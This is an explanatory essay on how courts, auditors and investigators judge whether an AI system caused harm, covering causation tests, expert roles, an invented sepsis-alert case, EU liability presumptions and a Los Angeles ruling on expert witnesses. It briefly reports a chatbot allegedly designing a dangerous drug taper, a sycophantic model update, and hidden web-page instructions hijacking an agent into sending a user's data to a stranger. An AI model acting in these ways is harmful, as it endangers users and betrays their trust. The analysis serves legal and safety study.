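# Who is qualified to judge whether an AI system caused harm

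## What has to be judged, and who might judge it

Courts, regulators, auditors and accident investigators now have to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused a harm, such as a death, an injury or a wrongly refused benefit. The answer depends on what the system did and why, what people did with its output and would have done without it, and how the harm came about, and few people are expert in all three.

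In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who had died earlier that year, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication. They say she cut her daily dose of the drug, lamotrigine, from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court had tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death. Even if the chat records fully supported the parents' account, somebody would still have to judge why the model produced that schedule, whether Wan would have stopped the drug anyway, and whether stopping it killed her, since people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even on their full dose.

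### Three kinds of expert

A domain specialist is an expert in the field where the harm occurred, such as a physician, a psychiatrist or a crash reconstructionist. For Wan's death, the specialist is a neurologist, who knows how quickly a patient can safely stop taking lamotrigine and how much stopping suddenly raises the risk of seizures. The neurologist does not know whether the model routinely produces schedules like the one in this conversation or did so only by chance.

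A machine-learning engineer builds, trains and runs models. With the right records, an engineer can say which version of the model answered and what hidden instructions the company had given it, and can rerun the conversation many times to count how often a similar schedule appears. The job does not teach engineers to judge whether the schedule was dangerous.

An interpretability researcher explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. They might find a pattern of internal activity that tracks whether a user is describing an illness, then test whether suppressing the pattern changes the answer. This provides evidence about the model, but doesn't show what Wan would have done without the chatbot. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, advise investigators to treat findings from inside a model as indicators rather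 than automatic proof of cause, because the methods are often approximate on large models and hard for outsiders to reproduce.

These experts do not match the three claims one to one. Two of them work on the machine, and there is no obvious expert for the claim about people. A psychiatrist may be able to assess that claim after a suicide, or a specialist in human factors after a crash, and sometimes the best witness is a friend who knew what the person was planning.

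Courts have long split causal questions this way when a chemical is the suspected cause of harm. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), written for US judges, describes how exposure scientists estimate how much of a substance entered the body, toxicologists work out what a given dose does, and epidemiologists check whether exposed populations fall ill more often. AI has no equally settled division of labour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that the field still lacks the standards, tools and trained investigators that specialists in disk and memory evidence already have.

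### What "caused" means

"Did ChatGPT cause the death?" is too vague a question to answer. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching module for law students, starts by specifying the suspected act and the outcome. The choice of act matters a good deal with AI, because it could be the one reply that contained the dosing schedule or the developer's decision to let the model answer dosing questions at all.

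In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve lawsuits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The plaintiffs who requested coordination based their claims on design features, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy (a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels). Such claims are expensive to prove. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), linking one design choice to one harmful output in a model with billions of parameters requires at least the skill and resources to audit inputs against outputs, and ideally access to the company's own systems.

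Once the act and the outcome are fixed, the basic test is whether the harm would have happened without the act. If it would not have, the act is a **but-for cause**. A but-for cause need not be sufficient for the harm, and every harm has more than one. Gold and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. Twenty years later the child, now a pilot, crashes a small plane and injures a passenger. The couple's decision is a but-for cause of those injuries. So an inquiry has to establish whether the AI system was *a* cause of the harm, and pointing to other causes does not settle that.

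This bears on most AI cases. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes the harm as typically coming from a mixture of human behaviour, failures of the AI system and poor oversight by others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, which involved a self-driving test vehicle, as a case where even detailed investigation may not reveal whether the cause lay in human oversight, sensor programming or wider flaws in the AI. Part of that difficulty comes from treating the three as competing explanations, when more than one could pass the but-for test if each were considered separately.

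The test is hard to apply when there is a *competing cause*, meaning another route to the same outcome. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. This history matters, but it cannot decide the case alone, since a person already at high risk may die because of a chatbot or may die regardless. Timing also matters. Gold and colleagues discuss a carcinogen that brings on at 35 a cancer the patient would otherwise have developed at 40, and they count it as the cause of the five-year difference. By the same reasoning, an expert on Raine's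 death has to ask whether, without ChatGPT, he would still have died when he did.

US courts also often use the term **substantial factor** for an act that played a substantial part in producing the harm. Some courts have applied this test loosely, but when the American Law Institute adopted it in its first Restatement of Torts in the 1930s, a substantial factor still had to be a but-for cause, with one exception. Gold and colleagues illustrate the exception with two careless campers whose separate fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so neither is a but-for cause, but the law treats both as causes. The AI equivalent would be a patient who got the same dangerous schedule from a chatbot and an online forum and followed it, when either source alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

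**General causation** means that something can cause a given kind of harm, and **specific causation** means that it caused the particular harm in question. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology* that plaintiffs in lawsuits over toxic substances must prove both. Evidence of general causation may not establish specific causation, because most scientific evidence concerns groups. In the 1950s, the epidemiologists Doll and Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, but they could not tell which of the smokers with lung cancer had developed it because of smoking.

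To decide whether evidence about a group proves harm to an individual, civil courts ask whether it is **more likely than not** that the exposure caused the harm. Lawyers also call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and it means a probability above one half. If exposed people suffer a harm at *R* times the usual rate, the share of their cases that would not have occurred without the exposure is (*R* − 1)/*R*. For Doll and Hill's smokers, that share is nine in ten. At *R* = 2 it is half, so the standard is met when *R* is above 2, provided the individual resembles the average member of the group. Nobody has an estimate of *R* for a newly released chatbot, so the proof has to come from other evidence.

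In 1910 the city of Rochester, New York, carelessly let sewage-tainted river water into its drinking supply, and a factory worker named Stubbs caught typhoid. Gold and colleagues reprint the judgment in his case. His evidence that the water had made him ill came from people with quite different jobs. The waterworks superintendent testified that the river water was unfit to drink. A chemist had found 20 to 30 times the normal level of salt in a tap sample, which pointed to sewage. Physicians believed contaminated water had caused his illness, and 58 other people who drank it had also caught typhoid. The city replied that Stubbs had to rule out every other source of the disease, including sources unknown to medicine. In 1919 New York's highest court rejected that demand and ordered a new trial, because a jury could reasonably infer the cause from his evidence.

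### Cause, fault and liability

Whether the system caused the harm is a question of fact. Whether anyone behaved badly is a separate question, and so is whether anyone must pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide blame after AI accidents, separates these questions. Its participants considered whether each party had helped cause the harm, and separately whether that party had intended it, should have prevented it, and could have done so with reasonable effort.

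Causation, fault and liability can each occur without the others. A pilot's parents are a cause of his crash, since he would not exist without them, but they did nothing wrong. A developer that skips its safety tests is at fault even if the harm would have happened with perfect testing. Courts also sometimes excuse a defendant who did cause the harm, on the ground that the law should not extend liability so far. They usually call this limit "proximate cause", which is an unfortunate name because the limit is a judgment about responsibility that no scientist can settle. Compensation can even be paid without deciding the cause. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reports that about 60% of awards from the US vaccine injury fund come from settlements with no official finding on cause. An engineer who testifies that a company "should have blocked" an answer has therefore moved from cause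 to fault, where engineering knowledge may show what was feasible but cannot determine what the company owed its users.

### Four roles and their standards of proof

An **investigator** works out what happened in an incident and why, usually to prevent others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls prevention the main goal of incident analysis. Investigators share no single standard of proof. The US National Transportation Safety Board states a "probable cause" for each accident. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's worked example about a rogue financial assistant, the investigators grade each claim as high, medium or low confidence. Grading suits prevention because a company can repair a likely fault before it is sure.

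An **auditor** examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria, before or after an incident. One criterion might be that the developer tests every new model for dangerous medical advice. The auditor reports whether the developer met it. How sure the auditor must be depends on the terms of the audit. Financial auditors, for comparison, offer "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of assurance but not certainty. An auditor who finds that a safeguard was missing has not shown that its absence hurt anyone.

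An **expert witness** gives a court an opinion that the judge or jury could not form unaided, but leaves the decision to them. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs this testimony. Lawyers often ask medical experts to state their opinions to a "reasonable medical certainty". Wong, Gostin and Cabrera (2025), in *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony*, report that most courts take this to mean "more likely than not", and that practising doctors have no equivalent phrase. A doctor treating a patient often keeps several hypotheses open and does not have to meet a standard of proof, so even an excellent clinician may never have had to answer the question a court will ask.

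The **decision-maker** is a judge, a jury or a regulator. The standard of proof is more likely than not in a civil case and beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal one. Judges do not have to be programmers, but Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, want them to know which questions to ask, beginning with how people are using the model and whether its designers meant it for that use. Jurors bring their own intuitions about cause, and the description of a system can sway them. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, people who saw an AI system split into a language model and the agentic tool built around it judged the tool to be more causal than the model.

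Regulators can act on less proof of causation than a plaintiff needs to win a lawsuit. Gold and colleagues write that a US regulator of health risks needs only general causation, and may need only "sufficient" or "substantial" evidence of it. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, and a provider may have to report one when a causal link is only reasonably likely. A company could therefore be right to report a death to a regulator and still win a lawsuit over it.

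### Kinds of expertise and levels of access

Whatever the role, a candidate's usefulness depends on what they can do and what they can see. On the first, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. **Contributory expertise** is the ability to do the work of a field, such as training a model or treating a patient. A neurologist who regularly takes patients off lamotrigine has contributory expertise on the medical question in Wan's case. **Interactional expertise** is fluency in a field's language and reasoning, gained through long conversation with its practitioners, without the ability to do its work. A lawyer who has spent years among machine-learning engineers may be able to follow their arguments and spot a weak one, yet be unable to train a model.

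Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access to a system. **White-box access** means having the model's internals and its training data. **Grey-box access** means having the logs and deployment records, such as the operator's instructions and the traces of any tools the system used, but not the internals. **Black-box access** means having only inputs and outputs. The level depends on the material a person has, not on their title. If a family hires a leading interpretability researcher and provides only a dead relative's chat history, the researcher starts with black-box access.

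## Breaking a claim of harm into questions for different experts

An investigator can't pick the right experts until the claim of harm is divided into questions that one person can answer. A practical method is to list the events in the causal chain, from what the system did to the injury. The investigator turns each step from one event to the next into a question that compares what happened with a stated alternative, and only then looks for someone who can answer it.

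For Bowen Wan's death, on her parents' account, the list might read: ChatGPT produced a tapering schedule, Wan followed it, the lamotrigine in her blood fell too fast, and she died of a seizure. "If ChatGPT had only told her to ask her neurologist, would she still have stopped the drug when she did?" is a better question than "Did Wan follow the schedule?", because she could have followed it even if she had already decided to stop. Spelling out the alternative makes it clear that a neurologist can't answer the question. The answer might be in her messages, or the people she talked to might know it.

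The chain can also run backwards from the system's behaviour to its causes. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) do this for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They look for causes in the agent's training and design, in the conditions it was working under, and in its own errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They then match each suspected cause to records that could test it, such as activity logs or details of the tools. In one of their examples, hidden instructions on a web page hijack an agent, which sends a user's private data to a stranger. Both the page and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads are causes. An investigator should ask about each separately, because what would have happened without it, and how to fix it, differ for each cause.

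The part of the causal chain inside the AI system sometimes can't be split cleanly into separate questions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have together made the model sycophantic, so an engineer who tested each change separately could have found no problem with any of them.

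### An invented hospital case

The following case and its figures are invented. A hospital uses an AI system that monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. For one patient, the alert comes six hours late. Staff start treatment when it arrives, but the patient dies. Her family says the late alert caused her death.

| Link | Question | Who could answer it | Probability |
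|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Would a sound system have alerted in time for this patient? | A machine-learning engineer | 0.8 |
| Response | If the alert had come in time, would staff have acted on it? | Someone who knows how this ward handles alerts | 0.7 |
| Treatment | If staff had acted then, would the patient have lived? | A physician who treats sepsis | 0.25 |

The late alert is a but-for cause only if the answer to all three questions is yes, so the probabilities multiply: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.14. Causation is a single thing to prove, so the probability of the whole chain must exceed one half. The family has therefore not shown causation on the balance of probabilities, even though the engineer and the ward specialist each said "probably".

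If the physician's figure were 0.9, the product would be 0.504 and the family would narrowly succeed. But if the physician would accept anything from 0.85 to 0.95, the product could be anywhere from 0.476 to 0.532, so the family could win or lose. The arithmetic is most useful for showing which link the outcome depends on, and the estimates are too imprecise for a court to decide the case on the third decimal place.

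Multiplying is only correct because the figures are conditional, meaning that each one assumes a yes to the questions above it. In symbols:

P(causation) = P(alert) × P(response | alert) × P(treatment works | alert and response)

The upright bar means "given", so 0.7 is the chance that staff would have acted on the alert a sound system would have sent for this patient, not the share of all alerts they act on. Suppose the engineer reached 0.8 by imagining a more sensitive system, while the ward specialist took 0.7 from records of the old one. The more sensitive system would also raise more false alarms, and staff who see many false alarms learn to ignore alerts. The two figures would then assume different systems, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. The investigator therefore has to define the "sound system" once, in writing, for all the experts.

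The physician's figure also depends on the fact that the patient died. Suppose that out of 100 similar patients, 40 die when treatment starts six hours late and 30 die when it starts promptly. A physician asked whether prompt treatment would have saved her might answer "70%", since 70 in 100 survive with it. But 60 of those 70 would have survived late treatment too, and she died after late treatment, so she belongs with the 40. Prompt treatment would have saved 10 of those 40, assuming it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, so the correct probability is 0.25. Using 0.7 in the chain instead would raise the product to 0.39, almost three times too high.

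The questions depend on the accusation. If the family says the hospital should never have bought the system, the comparison is with a ward where nurses check for sepsis themselves, and the engineer's figure of 0.8 is no longer needed.

### When the law pays for a lost chance

Under the ordinary rule, the family recovers nothing at a probability of 0.14 and full damages at 0.504. Some US states soften this rule in medical malpractice cases with **loss-of-chance** rules, which treat the lost chance of survival as an injury. The highest court of Massachusetts adopted one in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), making damages proportional to the drop in the patient's chances. In the hospital case, prompt treatment would have raised the chance of survival from 60% to 70%. A court with such a rule could find it more likely than not that a sound system would have led to prompt treatment, since 0.8 ×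 0.7 is 0.56, and then award a tenth of the damages for a death.

Courts made these rules for doctors' mistakes, so a family suing a software company may not be able to use them. Other courts reject them even in medical cases, as the House of Lords did in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a case about a delayed cancer diagnosis. In toxic-substance cases, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) found in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* that no court had divided damages according to the probability that the substance caused the harm, although the US judge Richard Posner had argued for doing so.

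### From a relative risk to a probability

The physician's 0.25 comes from the same formula as the nine in ten for Doll and Hill's smokers. With RR for the relative risk, the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the usual rate, it reads:

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

In the hospital case, the exposure is late treatment, RR is 40/30, and the formula gives 0.25. For the formula to give 0.9, RR would have to be 10.

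Courts often look for a relative risk (RR) above 2, where the probability that the exposure caused the harm passes one half. Green and colleagues stress that courts adapted this threshold from the science themselves and that epidemiologists do not use one. The judges' manual containing their guide has since appeared in a fourth edition (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025, *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*), though much of the epidemiology chapter carries over, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*.

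Judges disagree about how strictly to apply the threshold. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists a federal appeals court that made it a condition for admitting epidemiological testimony on specific causation. A federal court in New Jersey, quoted by Green and colleagues, refused to treat an RR of 2 as a "password" and weighed it alongside the other evidence. The looser view is better, because the threshold is decisive only if every other link is certain. If the alert and response links have a combined probability of 0.56, the hospital family would need an RR above 9.3.

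The formula also rests on assumptions that often fail for an individual, such as that the person resembles the group average. Green and colleagues cite an example in which an RR of 1.5 averages a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk for the rest. The formula gives everyone a probability of one third. If background risks are equal, the right figure is 0.8 for the vulnerable tenth and 0.09 for everyone else. A chatbot that is harmless to most users and dangerous to a few would produce this sort of average, and an expert who knows which group the dead person belonged to has better evidence than the study provides.

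A lower RR can also be enough when more is known about the individual. Suppose certain genes account for half the background cases of a disease, and tests show that the claimant doesn't carry them. That rules out the cause of half the background cases, so an RR above 1.5 is enough to make the exposure the more likely cause.

Causes can also combine. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but the two together multiply it by 50 to 60, so neither figure alone fits a smoker who worked with asbestos. Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that a cause usually needs other causes to produce its effect, and that how strong it looks depends on how common those other causes are. A late sepsis alert is dangerous on a ward where staff wait for alerts, but nearly harmless where a nurse checks every patient hourly.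 An RR from one hospital may therefore be useless in another.

For AI, the most problematic assumption is that the exposure protects nobody. If a chatbot prevents 30 of the 100 suicides a group would otherwise have in a year but causes 30 others, the total is still 100. The RR is then 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though the chatbot caused 30 of the deaths. Even a large, well-run study that found no overall increase in suicides therefore could not rule out that a chatbot caused a particular suicide. If an exposure brings forward harms that would have happened later anyway, the formula also understates how often it did so.

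### Links that need no expert

Some links are matters of common experience. Any employee who can explain the hospital's log can prove when the alert arrived. If a delivery robot knocks a man down, nobody needs a doctor to say that the fall broke his leg, but his lawyers would need one to say that the fall caused his stroke a month later.

Jurors can also sometimes find a design defect without an engineer. Under the **consumer-expectation test**, which many US states use in some form, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are pending in California, whose Supreme Court limited the test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a car-crash case. Jurors there may use the test only when a product's users know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect, and experts may not then testify about what consumers expect.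 When ordinary people have no idea how a design should perform, jurors must weigh its risks and benefits, usually with expert help.

AI products will probably fall on both sides of that line. Most people would have a firm view on whether a chatbot should help a teenager plan a suicide, but hardly anyone knows how many cases of sepsis a good alert system should miss. The test also only deals with defect, so a jury that finds a chatbot defective still has to decide whether the defect caused the death.

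### Presumptions in EU law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the European Union's new law on defective products, lets a claimant win without proving every step of the claim. It treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU set by a correction in May 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, but an older AI system may come under the new rules if it changes enough. According to DataGuidance, a substantial modification through an update or continuous learning counts as putting the product on the market at the time of the change.

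Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had yet to put a bill before parliament. A directive binds governments, not companies, so a court in a country that misses the deadline cannot simply apply it against a manufacturer.

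The starting point is still that the claimant proves the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 then makes exceptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if any one of these conditions holds:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, after the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk of the damage suffered.
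- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

The court must presume the causal link once it has established that the product is defective and that the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, but shows that what remains unproved is likely. DataGuidance points to a recital in the directive's preamble under which claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish that difficulty. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

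The effect would be large for the hospital family. A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a sepsis alert's clearly is, the court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. If the court found the alert defective, it would presume causation, because death from sepsis is the kind of damage a late alert would produce. It would do so even though the calculated probability is 0.14. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption with the ward's records and a physician's estimate of 0.25, although Article 10 does not fix how strong a rebuttal must be. In practice, the manufacturer would have to pay for those experts, and would lose if nobody could produce good evidence.

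The argument for presumptions is that the manufacturer has the model, the logs and the engineers, while the family has only a death certificate. The German think tank cep reasoned similarly about an earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Its *AI Liability* called a presumption of causality appropriate because of AI's complexity. EU judges were already moving this way. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty.

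The objection to a presumption is that it can make a company pay for harm its product did not cause. Mondaq also describes *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), in which the EU's highest court let national judges infer from "serious, specific and consistent" presumptions that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus. A claimant may have no other way to prove a true case, but such inferences also let a judge award compensation for an illness that only happened to follow the vaccination. The companies most at risk would be those whose products are used where people are already dying, such as makers of sepsis alerts.

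The case for presumptions seems strong for the alert link and weaker for the other two. The manufacturer can rerun its own model, but it may know no more than the family about how the ward's nurses respond to alerts or how ill the patient was, because the hospital holds those records. The proposed AI Liability Directive drew about the same line, since its presumption covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. Comments published by the Council of the European Union included the complaint that victims would still have to prove that the output caused the damage. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member replied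 that the AI Act was enough.

### One expert for everything, and links nobody asked about

Where no presumption helps, a party may be tempted to have one impressive witness testify to every link in the chain. A sepsis physician who testifies that "the late alert killed her" has medical knowledge of only the treatment link, and is assuming that a sound system would certainly have alerted in time and that staff would certainly have acted. Even if the physician is right to put the treatment link at 0.9, the court hears 90% when the whole chain supports about 50%.

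One person can still answer two questions if they have grounds for both answers. Green and colleagues observe that US courts care more about the basis of an opinion than about the witness's profession. One court let a vascular surgeon testify on general causation despite the objection that he was not an epidemiologist. Another rejected a clinician's opinion because it was an off-the-cuff "curb side" one. By that standard, a physician who had studied a year of the ward's responses to alerts could also speak about the response link.

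A missing step in the argument is harder to notice, because every witness may be right about their own part. In **differential etiology**, an expert lists the possible causes of a patient's illness and rules them out until one is left. Green and colleagues quote a Virginia court's warning that the expert must also "rule in" the remaining cause by showing that it can produce such an illness. A psychiatrist might carefully rule out bereavement, drugs and earlier illness as causes of a user's breakdown and conclude that a chatbot was responsible, even though nobody had asked whether conversations like those can cause a breakdown.

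Someone without the right expertise may also have answered one of these questions long before the case began. In litigation over the 1976 swine flu vaccine, an expert relied on a study of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Medical clerks had decided which patients had the syndrome, without help from a physician who knew the diagnostic criteria. The court criticised the study and struck out the expert's testimony. An equivalent in AI cases is contractors labelling thousands of chat logs as "harmful" or "safe" before any clinician sees them.

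In the hospital case, the response link is the most likely to be left out, because an engineer's work stops at the alert and a physician's starts with the treatment. Much of the evidence for this link is organisational. Sidhu and colleagues argue that tracing an incident requires records of oversight and escalation procedures as well as technical logs. A hospital that keeps only the logs may be unable to say what its staff would have done. With the treatment link at 0.9, leaving out the response link raises the result from 0.504 to 0.72, which makes a nearly even case look much stronger. The investigator can catch the omission by checking that each question starts from the event where the previous one ended.

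## What specialists in the field of the harm can establish

A domain specialist usually judges the last part of the causal chain, from what a person saw or did to the injury. The specialist reads studies of many people to assess general causation and examines one person's history to assess specific causation. Someone good at one is not necessarily good at the other. In 2025, a Los Angeles judge excluded a clinician who had treated many patients but had not studied the research.

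### Whether the exposure can cause the harm

Evidence of general causation often begins with an association, meaning that the harm is more common among exposed people. One example appears in *Social Media Cases* (2025), a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling on expert witnesses in lawsuits against the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In a survey of US high-school students, frequent social media users had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness and a 21% higher risk of seriously considering suicide. Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician who relied on the survey, accepted that sadness might lead teenagers to social media rather than the reverse. Something else, such as bullying at school, could also cause both.

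In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, who had worked with Doll on the smoking studies, set out nine things to consider before treating an association as a cause. The table applies them to the claim that chatbots can cause psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions.

| Consideration | Question | Evidence that would bear on chatbots and psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among exposed people? | Rates of psychosis in users and similar non-users |
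| Consistency | Do studies by different people in different places agree? | The same result in several countries and with several products |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one harm or with many? | A link to delusions but not to unrelated illnesses |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Dated chats, compared with the first symptoms |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Higher rates among heavier users, unless heavy use is itself an early symptom |
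| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Signs that agreeing with a delusion strengthens it |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else is known about the harm? | National rates of psychosis as chatbot use spread |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the harm? | Trials in which some users cut down |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harm? | Cases of one person taking on another's delusion |

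Hill wrote that none of his nine viewpoints could settle by itself whether one thing caused another, although a cause must come before its effect. Experts therefore have to weigh the evidence rather than treat the nine as a checklist, and two competent experts can disagree.

A new AI product will have few studies of its effects, so it matters how much published evidence a court requires. The Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, relied on two California appellate decisions. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work, and the trial court excluded his experts because no study had linked the exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may draw a conclusion no published study has reached, and that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose merely because the research is unfinished.

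The expert in *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), by contrast, was excluded, and the appeal court upheld that decision. He blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure based on one trial result, which he admitted could have been chance. He ignored human studies that found no such risk, used animal studies he was not qualified to analyse, and made errors in applying six of Hill's nine considerations. An expert on chatbots could therefore be allowed to testify in California with thin evidence, but probably not if they leave out studies that contradict their view.

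### Whether it harmed this person

Even if social media caused all of the extra sadness in that survey, it would account for only about a quarter of the cases among frequent users. Proving that it harmed a particular user also requires evidence about that user.

If a man develops delusions after months of long conversations with a chatbot, a psychiatrist using differential etiology would have to consider schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, stimulants, cannabis, severe sleep loss and brain inflammation. Drug tests, scans, family history and interviews can rule some of these out. The psychiatrist would also look for symptoms from before the first long conversation, perhaps in messages to friends. Psychosis often builds up over months, and the man might have turned to the chatbot because he was already falling ill.

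Drug-safety specialists also ask whether a symptom fades when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they start again. The same question is worth asking about a chatbot. But people who stop using one during a crisis often start treatment and sleep better at the same time, and a doctor could not ethically restart the conversations to test whether the symptom returns.

Ruling out other causes is weak evidence that a chatbot caused an illness when many cases of that illness have no known cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 heavy chatbot users develop psychosis. The cause is a known illness or drug in 50 of them, something medicine cannot identify in 40, and the chatbot in 10. If a psychiatrist rules out every known cause for one of these patients, the chance that the chatbot was responsible rises only from 10% to 20%. This reasoning is therefore much stronger for a rare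 illness whose causes doctors understand than for depression.

Someone also has to confirm that the exposure happened. In one of the Los Angeles cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025), Snap argued that accounts linked to the plaintiff's phone number showed less than four minutes of total use. His lawyers replied that he probably had other accounts. A psychiatrist can't settle that dispute, but any opinion about what Snapchat did to him depends on how much he used it.

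If it is certain that the man read the chatbot's replies, a psychiatrist may be able to say that they made his condition worse, and even which ones mattered most. Psychiatry has no method for finding out why the model wrote them. A psychiatrist who testifies that the chatbot was "built to agree with him" needs an engineer's evidence that it was designed to do so.

### Eleven experts in Los Angeles

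Hundreds of young users and their families sued in coordinated proceedings known as JCCP 5255, alleging that the design of the platforms caused addiction, depression, eating disorders and other harm. They offered eleven experts on general causation, and Kuhl excluded one of them on 22 September 2025.

Kuhl paid more attention to what each person had studied than to their title. Drew Cingel is a professor of communication, not a psychologist, but he had researched social media and adolescents for over a decade. Kuhl let him testify that the platforms harm mental health, but not define a psychiatric diagnosis. Christakis did not need to be a computer scientist to describe how features affect the children who use them. Jean Twenge, a psychologist, had first learned of Hill's considerations from another expert's blog post, but Kuhl let her apply them because Twenge was qualified to study the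 subject she was applying them to.

The excluded expert was Lotte Rubaek, a Danish clinical psychologist with more than eighteen years' experience, who leads a specialist group on self-harm and sat on Meta's advisory board on suicide. She wanted to testify that the design of social media can cause self-harm. She had not reviewed the literature systematically or researched the effects of design features, and Kuhl found no method connecting her work with patients to that conclusion. Kuhl wrote that the conclusion went "beyond the expertise required to diagnose an individual patient". That reasoning would not stop a clinician like Rubaek from testifying about why one of her own patients harmed herself.

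Arturo Bejar, the only engineer among the eleven, had the opposite gap in expertise. He had run safety teams at Yahoo and Facebook and later advised Instagram, and Meta had once estimated that fewer than ten people in the world had his qualifications. Kuhl let him testify that infinite scroll, "likes" and notifications encourage excessive use, because he had spent years measuring how features change behaviour. He could also report his own tests of Instagram's safety features. No academic literature supported his method, but it was standard practice in the industry. He could not give an expert opinion that the platforms cause depression, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts.

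The plaintiffs could thus use Bejar to link design to excessive use, and the doctors and researchers to link use to illness. For a claim about a chatbot, an engineer could address the first link and a psychiatrist the second.

Kuhl's ruling expressly limits only two of the experts on the question of what the companies knew or intended. Mekelburg (2025) overstated this in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, reporting that she had barred all of the experts from discussing the companies' intent. Gary Goldfield may not say that the companies "knew or should have known" of the risks, and the psychiatrist Kara Bagot may not give opinions on their knowledge or intent. Neither had any special skill in judging what a company knew, but both may still use internal company documents to explain their views on harm. Bejar could describe what he saw and heard at Meta, because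 he would then be an ordinary witness to events.

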